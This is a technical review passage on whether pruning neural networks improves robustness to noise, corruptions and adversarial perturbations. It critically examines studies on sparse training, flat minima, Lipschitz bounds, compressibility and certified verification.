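Wu and colleagues write that every method beat dense training in all nine cases, but GraNet only tied it on CIFAR-10-C. The gains are consistent but small, at most 1.1 points on images and 1.4 to 2.7 on video. The sparse networks trained for the same number of epochs as the dense ones, so longer training cannot explain the gains.

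The gains were largest for noise. On ImageNet-C, MEST improved accuracy under the most severe Gaussian and impulse noise by nearly 25% in relative terms.

On ImageNet, the gain from dynamic sparse training is smaller than the difference between two laboratories' dense networks. Wu and colleagues' dynamic sparse training scored 38.7% on ImageNet-C, 0.3 points above their dense network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, also trained a dense ResNet-50 for 90 epochs, and it scored 39.2%. Their table lists the same 38.7% for dynamic sparse training, half a point below their dense network.

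Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to implicit regularisation. In trained networks, the removed connections clustered on particular channels, which suggests that the method had largely disconnected less useful features. The researchers also removed either the high or the low frequencies from test images. The sparse networks were more accurate than the dense ones on images without high frequencies, and about equally accurate on images without low frequencies. The sparse networks thus seem to depend less on fine detail, which pixel noise corrupts.

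This is good evidence about which features the networks use, but not of reduced overfitting, because a network can depend on fine detail that is still valid on new clean images. Data augmentation also removed most of the advantage. On CIFAR-100-C, SET led dense training by 0.9 points, but by only 0.2 when both used Mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Wu and colleagues describe the techniques as complementary, but these results suggest that they largely overlap.

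These experiments also do not separate the effect of network size from the effect of sparse connections, because the dense networks had more parameters. At 10% sparsity, the sparse ResNet-50 had 23.0 million weights, while the dense one had 25.6 million. A large network loses little capacity when a tenth of its weights are removed, so the results are compatible with Timpl and colleagues' claim that robustness falls when capacity does.

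How much capacity a network can spare also depends on how much training data it has. In *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on images containing noise or blur. With the full training set, sparse networks beat dense ones mainly at low sparsity. With 30% of the data, SET and SNIP (which prunes at initialisation) did best relative to the dense network at high sparsity. The researchers suggest that highly sparse networks lack the capacity to learn from many difficult images but overfit less when there are few. Ahia and colleagues found the same dependence on data in translation.

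## Pruning as noise during training

Another explanation concerns the training process rather than properties of the finished network, such as its number of weights or the sparsity of its connections. Each time a pruning method removes weights, the remaining weights must adapt to the abrupt loss. On this account, the disturbance regularises the network, and the final parameter count does not matter.

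Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* that pruning acts as noise during training, to explain why it can raise test accuracy even though larger networks usually generalise better.

### An extreme case of DropConnect

DropConnect is a regulariser that switches weights off at random during training. At each step it replaces a weight w with b · w, where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If p = 0.5, a weight of 0.4 acts as 0.4 in about half of the steps and as 0 in the rest. The network therefore has to learn features that don't depend on any single connection. Setting p = 0 removes a weight at every step, so doing this only for the weights that a pruning method selects is the same as pruning them.

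Pruning resembles noise only when a weight is removed. Afterwards p = 0, so the variance of b · w, which is p(1 − p)w², is zero. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that pruning happens less often than dropout, is permanent and is not random.

If the shock is what helps, removing important weights should help more than removing unimportant ones. Bartoldson, Barbu and Erlebacher (2018), in *Enhancing the Regularization Effect of Weight Pruning in Artificial Neural Networks*, had already found this in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. After each epoch they set the largest weights in one layer to zero but let them keep training, and late in the 20-epoch run they removed the selected weights permanently. The network lost 85% of its parameters and reached 78% test accuracy, against 74.2% without pruning and 76.5% with dropout. Removing the smallest weights instead brought no significant gain.

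### Instability and final accuracy

To measure the shock, Bartoldson and colleagues recorded test accuracy immediately before and after each removal:

instability = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

Instability is the drop in accuracy caused by pruning divided by the accuracy before pruning, and stability is one minus instability. If pruning lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, instability is 8/80 = 0.10 and stability is 0.90. If accuracy falls only to 79.2%, instability is 0.01.

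They trained VGG11 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 325 epochs and removed whole filters from the last four convolutional layers during training. Different versions removed the smallest, the largest, or random filters, either about 1% of a layer at a time or 13% or 14% at longer intervals. They ran every version ten times. All versions of a network were pruned within a single training run and ended with the same number of parameters, 42% fewer than the dense VGG11 or 46% fewer than the dense ResNet18, so neither extra epochs nor parameter count can explain the differences between them.

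Less stable pruning led to higher final accuracy. The correlation between stability and accuracy was −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18, so stability accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy in VGG11 and less than a fifth in ResNet18. Scoring filters differently strengthened the correlations to −0.88 and −0.65.

The table shows average results for ResNet18. The rows for 59% come from only three runs each.

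| Filters removed | Parameters removed | Average stability | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest, in small steps | 46% | 99.96% | 87.65% |
| Smallest, in large steps | 46% | 99.47% | 87.72% |
| Largest, in large steps | 46% | 98.90% | 88.03% |
| Smallest, in small steps | 59% | 99.94% | 87.52% |
| Smallest, in large steps | 59% | 98.91% | 87.95% |
| Largest, in large steps | 59% | 98.14% | 87.48% |

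The two best results came at almost the same stability, 98.9%, and a larger shock reduced accuracy again. Noise used as a regulariser behaves this way, since too much dropout also does harm. However, the best and worst versions at 46% are only 0.4 points apart, and repeated runs of one version typically varied by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

These networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation, which left plenty of overfitting for pruning to reduce. Every network reached 100% training accuracy, but the dense VGG11 scored only 85.2% on test images. When Bartoldson and colleagues used a standard recipe with both regularisers, less stable pruning still did better than more stable pruning, but the pruned networks no longer beat the dense ones on average. With a gentler schedule, the pruned ResNet18 reached 94.41%, against 94.35% for the dense network. On CIFAR-100, the best pruned network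 beat the dense one by 0.13 points. The disturbance from pruning seems to have much the same effect as weight decay and augmentation, so it adds little when training already includes them.

### Putting the filters back

If the benefit of pruning comes from the shock and not from the lower parameter count, a network should keep that benefit when its removed filters return. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on VGG11, using the version of pruning that targeted the largest filters. They held the filters at zero for 1, 50 or 1,105 training batches instead of deleting them, then let them train again. The longest interruption lasted nearly three epochs of 391 batches each.

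Holding the filters at zero for 50 batches gave almost the same final accuracy as permanent pruning. Deleting the returned filters at the end of training caused a marked drop in accuracy, so the network was using them. After 1,105 batches at zero, however, the network had mostly learned to do without them, which makes the 50-batch result more informative. The benefit also remained when the filters returned with their old values instead of starting from zero.

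Adding Gaussian noise to the same filters for 1,105 batches, without zeroing anything, also raised accuracy substantially. So on clean labels, a temporary disturbance can produce the gain that many researchers attribute to having fewer parameters. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that narrower dense networks gained almost nothing when the labels were clean.

### Flat minima

Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that the disturbance from pruning works by steering training towards flat minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which every small change raises the loss, and it is flat if the loss rises slowly. For a single weight, moving a distance d from a minimum raises the loss by about ½hd², where h is the curvature. Moving by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.01 if h = 2 and by 1 if h = 200. The loss curve for new data is a slightly shifted version of the curve for training data,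 and a small shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum.

They measured flatness in VGG11 near the end of training, using 512 test images, in several ways:

- Curvature: the sum of the 100 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Each eigenvalue is the curvature in one direction.
- Gradient variation: how strongly the gradient depends on which images are used to compute it.
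- Distance: how far the weights can move in the most sharply curved directions before the loss rises by 0.1.

Another measure divided gradient variation by curvature. By every measure, less stable pruning led to flatter minima, and flatter minima had higher test accuracy.

Gradient variation is weaker evidence than it looks because it partly reflects test accuracy. It is roughly the average squared gradient over the test images, and confident mistakes add a lot to that average while confident correct classifications add almost nothing.

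Curvature has a different problem, because it can change when the network's predictions do not. VGG11 here uses batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output to a standard range, so multiplying a filter's weights by ten leaves the predictions unchanged but divides the curvature for those weights by 100. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a similar defect in a measure of flatness for a classifier's last layer. Adding the same numbers to every class's weights changes no prediction but can make the measure arbitrarily large. Even the standard convention of choosing one class as the zero point doubles the measure on average. A difference in measured flatness therefore need not reflect any difference in what two networks compute, though this does not make the correlations false.

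### When restored weights bring overfitting back

He et al. doubted that flatness could explain sparse double descent, their curve of test accuracy against sparsity. They argued that flatness cannot be compared fairly across sparsities, because a pruned network has fewer directions in which to move. They therefore restored the removed weights before comparing, so that all the networks had the same number.

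In their main test, they trained pruned ResNet-18s for 160 epochs on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels. They then restored the removed weights, starting at zero, and trained for another 160 epochs at the low learning rate of 0.001. The restored networks left their sparse solutions and overfitted severely, although such small steps should have kept them there if those solutions lay in broad, flat valleys. The training loss fell steadily along the straight line from the sparse solution to the new one, so the sparse solution was no longer a minimum once all the weights could move. The sparser the pruned network, the sharper the minimum it reached after restoration, and these minima were sharper than the original dense network's.

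He and colleagues prefer to explain the curve by learning distance, and suggest that sparsity keeps the weights near their initial values. But learning distance is flawed at high sparsity because it counts each removed weight as having moved to zero. If a network starts with the weights 0.3 and −0.4 and loses both, its learning distance is 0.5 although it has learned nothing. As sparsity approaches 100%, the distance approaches the size of the initial weights, regardless of the data. He and colleagues note that the measure becomes less informative once accuracy collapses.

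The apparently contradictory results of the two restoration tests can both hold. Bartoldson and colleagues returned the filters after a fraction of an epoch, in the middle of training on correct labels, while He and colleagues returned the weights after training had finished, on data full of errors that the sparse network had been unable to memorise. Returning the weights gave the network back the capacity to memorise those errors. Parameter count therefore matters when many labels are wrong, and the shock of pruning can help when few are. According to He and colleagues, noise from pruning might offset some of its harm on clean labels, which could be one reason why their curve does not appear there.

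The claims about flatness are harder to reconcile, although they too refer to different things. Bartoldson et al. compared networks of equal size, which avoids measuring flatness over different numbers of weight directions. He et al. measured sharpness at the solution a network reached after its pruned weights were restored, which gives little evidence of how flat the loss was around the sparse solution when those weights were held at zero.

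### From changes in weights to changes in inputs

Bartoldson and colleagues tested their networks only on clean images, so any link to noisy or adversarial inputs has to come from elsewhere. There is a mathematical reason to expect one. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W, and for any matrix A,

W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x

Changing the input by Ax thus has the same effect as changing the weights by WA. For example, brightening every image by 10% is the same as enlarging every first-layer weight by 10%. If a network's loss is flat with respect to those weights, it should change little when the images are brightened. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) uses this kind of substitution to connect flatness with robustness to input perturbations, though it notes that other terms, including how labels change near the training examples, can outweigh flatness.

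The argument is much weaker for attacks. Flatness describes the average loss over many images that all change according to one matrix A, while an attacker chooses a separate change for each image. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the average loss can stay low even when adversarial examples exist. For example, if an attack raises the loss on one image in a thousand from 0.1 to 5.1, the average rises by only 0.005.

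Opazo identified a further gap in a published robustness guarantee that relied on curvature alone. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient over the training set is zero, but the gradients for individual images are not. Suppose three training examples have the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best a classifier can do is give label 1 a probability of two thirds, where the three gradients cancel. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.0023, over 210 times the guarantee's limit. In five trained CIFAR-10 networks, Opazo changed the last hidden layer's output by up to 0.3% in the most harmful direction. For all 10,240 combinations of network and image, the loss rose by more than the curvature term alone would give.

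Flatness may still help in practice. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that it helps networks trained on adversarial examples. For pruned networks trained on ordinary images, the most direct evidence comes from methods that deliberately search for flat minima.

### Searching for sparse and flat networks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, look for weights that are both sparse and flat by solving

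min over w with at most d nonzero weights, of max over ‖v‖₂ ≤ ρ, of L(w + v)

The inner maximum is the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. If two minima both have a loss of 0.1 but curvatures of 2 and 200, the highest losses within ρ = 0.1 of them are 0.11 and 1.1, so the method favours the flatter one.

At each step, SAFE moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This technique, called sharpness-aware minimisation, also works on dense networks. A second term pulls the weights towards the nearest sparse network, which SAFE finds every 32 steps by keeping the d largest weights. At the end of training, SAFE sets the other weights to zero and needs no retraining, only a brief adjustment of the batch-normalisation statistics.

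Lee and colleagues compared SAFE with ADMM, a pruning method that also pulls the weights towards a sparse network but does not search for flatness. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and averaged three runs. Each cell of the table gives ADMM's accuracy first, then SAFE's. The PGD attack took ten steps and could change each pixel by at most 1/255.

| Sparsity | Clean images | CIFAR-10-C, severity 3 | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | PGD attack |
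|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.9% → 93.4% | 70.1% → 74.0% | 52.0% → 55.1% | 49.8% → 56.4% |
| 95% | 90.0% → 92.6% | 68.9% → 72.9% | 50.6% → 54.9% | 49.8% → 51.4% |
| 98% | 87.0% → 89.6% | 65.5% → 68.2% | 48.7% → 50.0% | 43.3% → 43.3% |
| 99% | 82.3% → 87.5% | 59.2% → 66.0% | 43.8% → 49.3% | 30.3% → 43.7% |
| 99.5% | 73.7% → 79.6% | 55.7% → 56.6% | 41.6% → 42.3% | 23.3% → 29.5% |

At 90% sparsity, SAFE's lead grew from 1.6 points on clean images to 3.9 on moderately corrupted ones and 6.6 under attack, so it was more robust than its clean accuracy would suggest. At 98%, its lead was about the same on corrupted images as on clean ones, and it had no lead under attack. SAFE's 43.7% accuracy under attack at 99% sparsity is doubtful, because it is higher than the accuracy at 98%, and a second PGD attack that matched the first within 0.2 points everywhere else gave 32.7%. If 32.7% is correct,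 SAFE's lead there is about 2 points instead of 13.

Part of SAFE's advantage comes from gradually strengthening the pull towards sparsity during training, rather than from flatness. When Lee and colleagues kept the pull constant, SAFE's clean accuracy was 92.1% at 90% sparsity and 90.8% at 95%, only 0.3 and 0.8 points above ADMM. The gradual schedule therefore produced most of the gain on clean images at these sparsities. They did not repeat the corruption tests with a constant pull, so the schedule's share of the robustness gain is unknown.

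Flatness is a more plausible explanation for the results with wrong labels. With 75% of the training labels wrong, ADMM's accuracy rose from 32.6% at 70% sparsity to 39.7% at 95%, as one would expect if sparsity limited memorisation. SAFE scored 67.0% and 64.3% at the same sparsities, so the training method helped far more than the extra sparsity did.

Sparsity explains little of the robustness to altered images, since for both methods accuracy on corrupted images fell each time sparsity increased. But Lee and colleagues did not test a dense network, with or without flatness-seeking training. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) tests a dense ResNet-50 trained with a flatness-seeking method. That network scored 44.6% on corrupted images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The best pruned network scored 44.5% at 80% sparsity and 43.2% at 90%, so sparsity added nothing to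 the benefit of flatness-seeking training.

That study also tested whether pruning weakens the search for flatness. With a fixed ρ, pruning to sparsity s multiplies the average shift per original weight by √(1 − s), which is about a third at 90% sparsity. Enlarging ρ to compensate changed accuracy on corrupted images by between −0.5 and +0.8 points. The rule for choosing which weights to prune mattered much more, with the best and worst rules 11.6 points apart at 90% sparsity. The worst rule came from AdaSAP, a method that *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks* (2023) introduced to make pruned networks robust to unfamiliar corruptions. In that paper's experiments, AdaSAP generally beat other pruning methods, so its advantage may depend on the training schedule.

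## Weight size and sensitivity to the input

Pruning could make a network more robust without reducing overfitting. The input affects the output only through the weights, so removing some of them may limit how much a change in the input can change the output. However, pruning can lower the upper bound on the change in the output while the actual change grows.

### Bounding how far the output can move

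The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number K for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − y‖

holds for all pairs of inputs x and y. If K = 3, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. As Han and Kim (2025) note in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, computing the exact constant of a whole network is often infeasible. An upper limit is easy to derive one layer at a time.

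A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector, and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The fixed vector cancels when one output is subtracted from another, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Only W can stretch the difference between two inputs, and it does so by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖₂, which is its largest singular value. The next layer can stretch the result again, so for a network with n layers

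K ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖Wₙ‖₂

Three layers with norms of 2, 3 and 1.5 give an upper limit of 9 on the Lipschitz constant. The true constant is usually lower, because a layer rarely maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most.

Setting a weight to zero can raise the spectral norm. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has a spectral norm of 1.41, but replacing the −1 with zero raises it to 1.62. For the input (1, 1), the −1 cancels the other weight in its row, so the original matrix gives (2, 0) and the pruned matrix gives (2, 1).

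Replacing the spectral norm with an upper bound that depends only on the sizes of the weights gives a limit that pruning cannot raise. One such bound is the Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Another is √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞), where ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of absolute values and ‖W‖∞ is the largest row sum. Removing a weight takes a positive term out of these sums, so neither bound can rise. In the example, the Frobenius norm falls from 2 to 1.73 while the true maximum stretch grows.

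A limit on how far a network's outputs can move protects a prediction only if the winning class leads by enough. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) state the standard guarantee in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*. For example, if the winning class leads another by 2 points, and that lead has a Lipschitz constant of 10 near the input, no input change smaller than 0.2 can put the other class ahead. Pruning can lower the constant, but it can also shrink the lead.

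Some evidence that a low limit on the output's rate of change helps comes from unpruned networks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compares two fully connected networks with the same 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, one with an upper limit of 15.2 and the other with 7,618.8. Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the lower limit kept more of its accuracy as the allowed perturbation grew. The two networks also used different training algorithms, so the limit may not account for the whole difference. The evidence for pruned networks is weaker, since Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that the measured rate of change rarely predicted accuracy on corrupted images.

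### A linear example

A linear classifier shows how pruning changes both the limit and the lead. Guo and colleagues analysed one that picks a class by the sign of the score w · x. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift this score by at most ε‖w‖₁, or ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The smallest change that reaches the decision boundary is therefore

distance = |w · x| / ‖w‖₁

Let w = (2, 0.5). Pruning the 0.5 lowers ‖w‖₁ from 2.5 to 2, with the following effects on four inputs.

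| Input | Score before → after | Distance before → after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.5 → 2 | 1 → 1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 → 2 | 1.2 → 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1.5 → 2 | 0.6 → 1 |
| (0.1, −1) | −0.3 → 0.2 | 0.12 → 0.1 |

The removed weight made up a fifth of ‖w‖₁. For (1, 2), it supplied a third of the score, so removing it brought the boundary closer. For (1, −1), it counted against the prediction, so removing it moved the boundary farther away. For the last input, pruning alone changed the predicted class, before any attack. The norm fell by the same amount in all four cases, so a lower norm alone does not show that a classifier has become more robust.

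Halving both weights would halve both the norm and the score, leaving every distance unchanged. Comparing the norms of two separately trained networks is therefore uninformative without also comparing their leads.

### A guarantee for pruned control policies

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, applied the layer-by-layer limit to reinforcement learning. They consider an attacker who falsifies a policy's observations by up to ε at every step. A robot's true position stays the same, but the policy acts on a slightly wrong one. If V is the total reward the policy can expect from a given state, with later rewards counting for less, and Ṽ is the same total under the worst attack, then

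V − Ṽ ≤ α · c · K̃ · ε

K̃ is the product of the layers' norms, using the smaller of the two quantities above for each layer. The constant α depends on the size of the rewards and how quickly later rewards lose value, and c depends on how the policy samples actions. Pruning cannot increase K̃ and does not change the other terms, so the right-hand side cannot increase.

The theorem assumes a feedforward network whose activation functions have bounded slopes. It covers policies that choose from a fixed set of actions and policies that sample actions from a Gaussian of fixed width. It also assumes that pruning removes individual weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Pedley and colleagues point out that training after pruning can enlarge the remaining weights and so raise K̃ again.

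The theorem shows that pruning lowers an upper bound on the loss, but the actual loss can still rise, so their summary that pruning never makes a policy less robust is too strong. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose, and in their own experiments it is extremely loose. With their settings for the one-legged robot hopper, the bound is about 5,900 · K̃ times the largest possible reward per step. The loss can never exceed 200 times that reward under any attack, so the bound is informative only if K̃ is below about 0.034. A policy with a K̃ that low would barely react to its observations. They also derive a tighter bound that depends on the policy's behaviour near each state, but pruning can raise that one.

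The left-hand side has the same weakness as the accuracy drop. A policy with every weight removed ignores its observations, so no attack can hurt it, and V − Ṽ is zero even though the robot falls over. Pedley and colleagues therefore also bound the total shortfall under attack with three terms:

- the unpruned policy's shortfall without attack
- the performance lost through pruning, which depends on how far the weights moved and how sensitive the outputs are to them
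- the robustness term α · c · K̃ · ε for the pruned policy

As sparsity rises, the second term of the bound tends to grow and the third falls. An intermediate sparsity could therefore be best, but the bound does not determine its value.

Pedley and colleagues tested how pruning affects robustness in three simulated robots, removing weights gradually during training after the first quarter of the run. The unpruned baseline had already been trained to act consistently when its observations changed slightly. In hopper, reward under attack rose until about 40% of the weights were gone, after which ordinary performance declined. In the two-legged walker2d, robustness rose at first but collapsed once more than 50% of the weights were removed. Halfcheetah, a running robot, kept its ordinary performance until about 70% were removed. They attribute the difference to the robots' dynamics, since halfcheetah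 moves smoothly and walker2d is unstable.

For each robot and pruning method, their appendix lists the sparsity with the highest average of normal and attacked reward. The figures below are for magnitude pruning, averaged over five runs and scaled so that the dense policy's reward is 1.

| Robot | Best sparsity | Reward without attack | Average reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
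| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Halfcheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.23 |

The results for hopper and halfcheetah count as gains in robustness by this measure, because the reward without attack barely changed. The walker2d policy gained more reward without attacks than with them, so it mainly became better at the task. Its best sparsity, 70%, also conflicts with the collapse past 50% that the text describes.

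Choosing the best sparsity after seeing the results makes the gains look larger than they would be on a fresh test. Random pruning, which Pedley and colleagues call the least reliable method, had the highest average reward under attack for all three robots when its sparsity was chosen this way. Individual runs also varied. The worst run with magnitude pruning, averaged over the attacks, reached 0.92 of the unpruned baseline for hopper and 0.53 for walker2d.

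The gains also depended on the attack. In hopper, pruning 40% to 60% of the weights added several hundred reward points under two attacks that disrupt the policy broadly. The gains were smaller and less consistent under an attack that searches for observations with a low predicted reward. Pedley and colleagues suggest that pruning lowers the policy's overall sensitivity but leaves it vulnerable in particular states.

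### Sensitivity in a few directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They study structured compressibility, which means that a few units or a few singular values hold most of a layer's total weight. An engineer can remove the rest of such a layer cheaply. For singular values, their limit on the maximum stretch is

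‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

Here h is the number of singular values, k is the number that dominate, and ε, which earlier denoted an attack budget, is the share of the sum of all singular values that comes from the rest. The spread β measures how far the k-th largest value is below the largest. With ‖W‖_F fixed, the limit rises as fewer values dominate.

A layer with four singular values of 1 has a Frobenius norm of 2 and preserves the size of any change in its input. A layer with one singular value of 2 and three of zero has the same Frobenius norm, but it doubles any change along the direction with the nonzero singular value. An attacker who finds that direction can change the layer's output twice as much with a perturbation of the same size.

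The formula gives 1 for the first layer and 4 for the second. The second layer's true maximum stretch is 2, so this formula can be loose too. But Barsbey and colleagues derive a lower limit, √((1 − hε²)/k) · ‖W‖_F, which gives exactly 1 and 2 in this example. Concentration therefore does increase the worst-case stretch of a single layer when its overall weight size stays the same. In a full network, the effect also depends on whether the strong directions of successive layers line up.

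To test the mechanism, they trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and penalised the sum of its singular values, rescaling the weights at every step to keep their Frobenius norm constant. As the penalty grew, the network tolerated more rank reduction, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the attacks increasingly pointed along the leading singular directions. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, attacks on the ordinary network used all 20 of the strongest directions, while attacks on the compressible network concentrated on a few.

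The same loss appeared in larger models when Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained transformers, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with a penalty that concentrates the weight in fewer units.

| Penalty strength | ViT: clean | ViT: under attack | Swin: clean | Swin: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
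| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

At the strongest penalty, Swin lost 1.4 points of clean accuracy but 30 points of accuracy under attack, so a general decline in quality cannot explain the result. These models still had all their units, so the experiment shows that training a network to be easy to prune can make it fragile, but does not show that pruning an ordinary network does. In a separate test, Barsbey and colleagues removed filters from a ResNet-18 and fine-tuned it, and its accuracy under attack fell much faster than its clean accuracy.

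They also looked at universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that fool a network on many different images. Enlarging all the weights made a network easier to attack one image at a time but did not make it vulnerable to universal perturbations. Concentrating the weights made it more vulnerable to both kinds of attack. This fits the proposed mechanism, because if a layer always stretches a direction strongly, an attacker can use that direction on any image.

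Feng and colleagues argue that moderate sparsity improves robustness by lowering the Lipschitz constant, while extreme sparsity harms it by raising the condition number, which is a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. Heavy pruning can set a whole row or column to zero, which makes the smallest singular value zero and the condition number infinite.

Poor conditioning can reduce robustness when an image lies mostly along a direction that the layer shrinks strongly. Suppose a layer has singular values of 1 and 0.01, and the image has length 1 along the second direction. The layer shrinks the image to length 0.01 but leaves a perturbation of length 0.05 along the first direction at 0.05, five times the length of the image. Feng and colleagues' theorem does not establish that this happens. It states that K/(2‖W‖) is at most the condition number. For a single linear layer,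 the left side never exceeds 1 and a condition number is never below 1, so the inequality holds at any sparsity. Their explanation rests on the observation that conditioning and robustness both worsen at high sparsity.

### How both results can hold

Pedley and colleagues keep the surviving weights fixed as others are removed, so the total weight size falls. Barsbey and colleagues hold the total size constant in their main tests and change how it is distributed. Retraining can turn the first case into the second. In the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), for example, pruning the −1 lowers the Frobenius norm from 2 to 1.73. If retraining then scales up the other three weights equally until the norm returns to 2, the maximum stretch becomes 1.87, compared with 1.41 before pruning.

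Barsbey and colleagues saw both effects in one experiment. They applied an ordinary penalty on whole filters to ResNet-18, which shrinks the weights as well as concentrating them. The network became slightly more robust at very low penalty strengths, then less robust as the penalty grew.

Which weights pruning removes also matters. Two units with incoming weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same ℓ2 length, but an attacker who can move every input by ε can shift the first by up to 4ε and the second by up to 2ε. Scattered zeros can therefore protect against ℓ∞ attacks even when the total weight size stays constant, as in Guo and colleagues' linear theory. Barsbey and colleagues similarly found that a penalty that pushes individual weights to zero could offset the harm from concentrating weight in a few units, but not the harm from low rank under ℓ2 attacks.

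### Proving that a prediction cannot change

Certified robustness requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction for a given input. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a program called a verifier finds such a proof. It is a lower bound on the true worst-case accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

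The simplest verifiers track a range of possible values through the network. If a layer's inputs lie within a radius r of their central values μ, its outputs before the activation function lie within |W|r of Wμ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For the linear classifier above with x = (1, −1) and ε = 0.5, the score is 1.5 ± 1.25. This range is entirely positive, so no perturbation of size up to ε can change the prediction. After pruning the weight of 0.5, the score is 2 ± 1.

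The computed ranges can be much wider than the true ones because the method ignores links between units. Suppose two units always equal each other, with values between 0 and 1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method gives a range of −1 to 1. Pruning both connections narrows the range to 0 without changing what the network computes, so its robustness is easier to prove but stays the same.

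ReLU units cause most of the difficulty in verification. A unit is unstable if perturbations within the budget could make its input either positive or negative. For an input between −1 and 3, a common method bounds the output from above with a straight line that rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. At an input of 0 the true output is 0, but the line allows values up to 0.75. Such errors build up from layer to layer. A verifier can remove them by treating the positive and negative cases separately, but 20 unstable units produce up to 1,048,576 combinations.

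Han and Kim study a method that replaces selected ReLU units with straight lines, which need no approximation. They describe pruning as a special case where the line is flat at zero.

### Easier proofs and sturdier networks

In *Can Pruning Improve Certified Robustness of Neural Networks?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether pruning makes ReLU networks easier to verify. They used a seven-layer convolutional network, the largest their verifier could handle on one 24 GB graphics card. They pruned it in 16 rounds, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values each time, and gave the verifier up to 300 seconds for each of 200 test images.

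They trained one set of networks on attacked images and another with certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for magnitude pruning with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| Training | Weights left | Clean | Under attack | Verified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 100% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 1.5% | 279 |
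| On attacked images | 3% | 62.2% | 55.4% | 23.5% | 135 |
| Certified | 100% | 54.1% | not reported | 43.0% | 6.7 |
| Certified | 13% | 61.0% | not reported | 50.1% | 6.7 |

With training on attacked images, pruning raised verified accuracy by 22 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 13. Worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 1.5% to 68.6% for the dense network and from 23.5% to 55.4% for the pruned one. These ranges overlap, so the results do not show which network is more robust. The verifier averaged 279 of its 300 seconds per image on the dense network, so it probably ran out of time on most images, and some of the images it did not verify may be robust.

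Li and colleagues found that the share of unstable units generally fell as sparsity rose, which helps explain the faster proofs. They also note that having fewer unstable units reduces what a network can represent, because a network with none would act as a single linear function within the perturbation budget.

Under certified training, pruning raised both clean and verified accuracy by about 7 points. This is better for the user, since more predictions are both correct and proven, but most of the gain comes from better classification. The share of correct predictions that the verifier could prove rose only from 79% to 82%. The best result, 51.2% verified accuracy, came from adding a penalty on unstable units during training. This 8.2-point gain appears under standard training in the abstract but under certified training in the tables. At a budget of 8/255, magnitude pruning raised verified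 accuracy only from 29.3% to 29.8%.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Li and colleagues verified every network from the 16 rounds and reported the one with the highest verified accuracy. The adversarial-training results also come from a single run, while the certified-training results are averaged over five.

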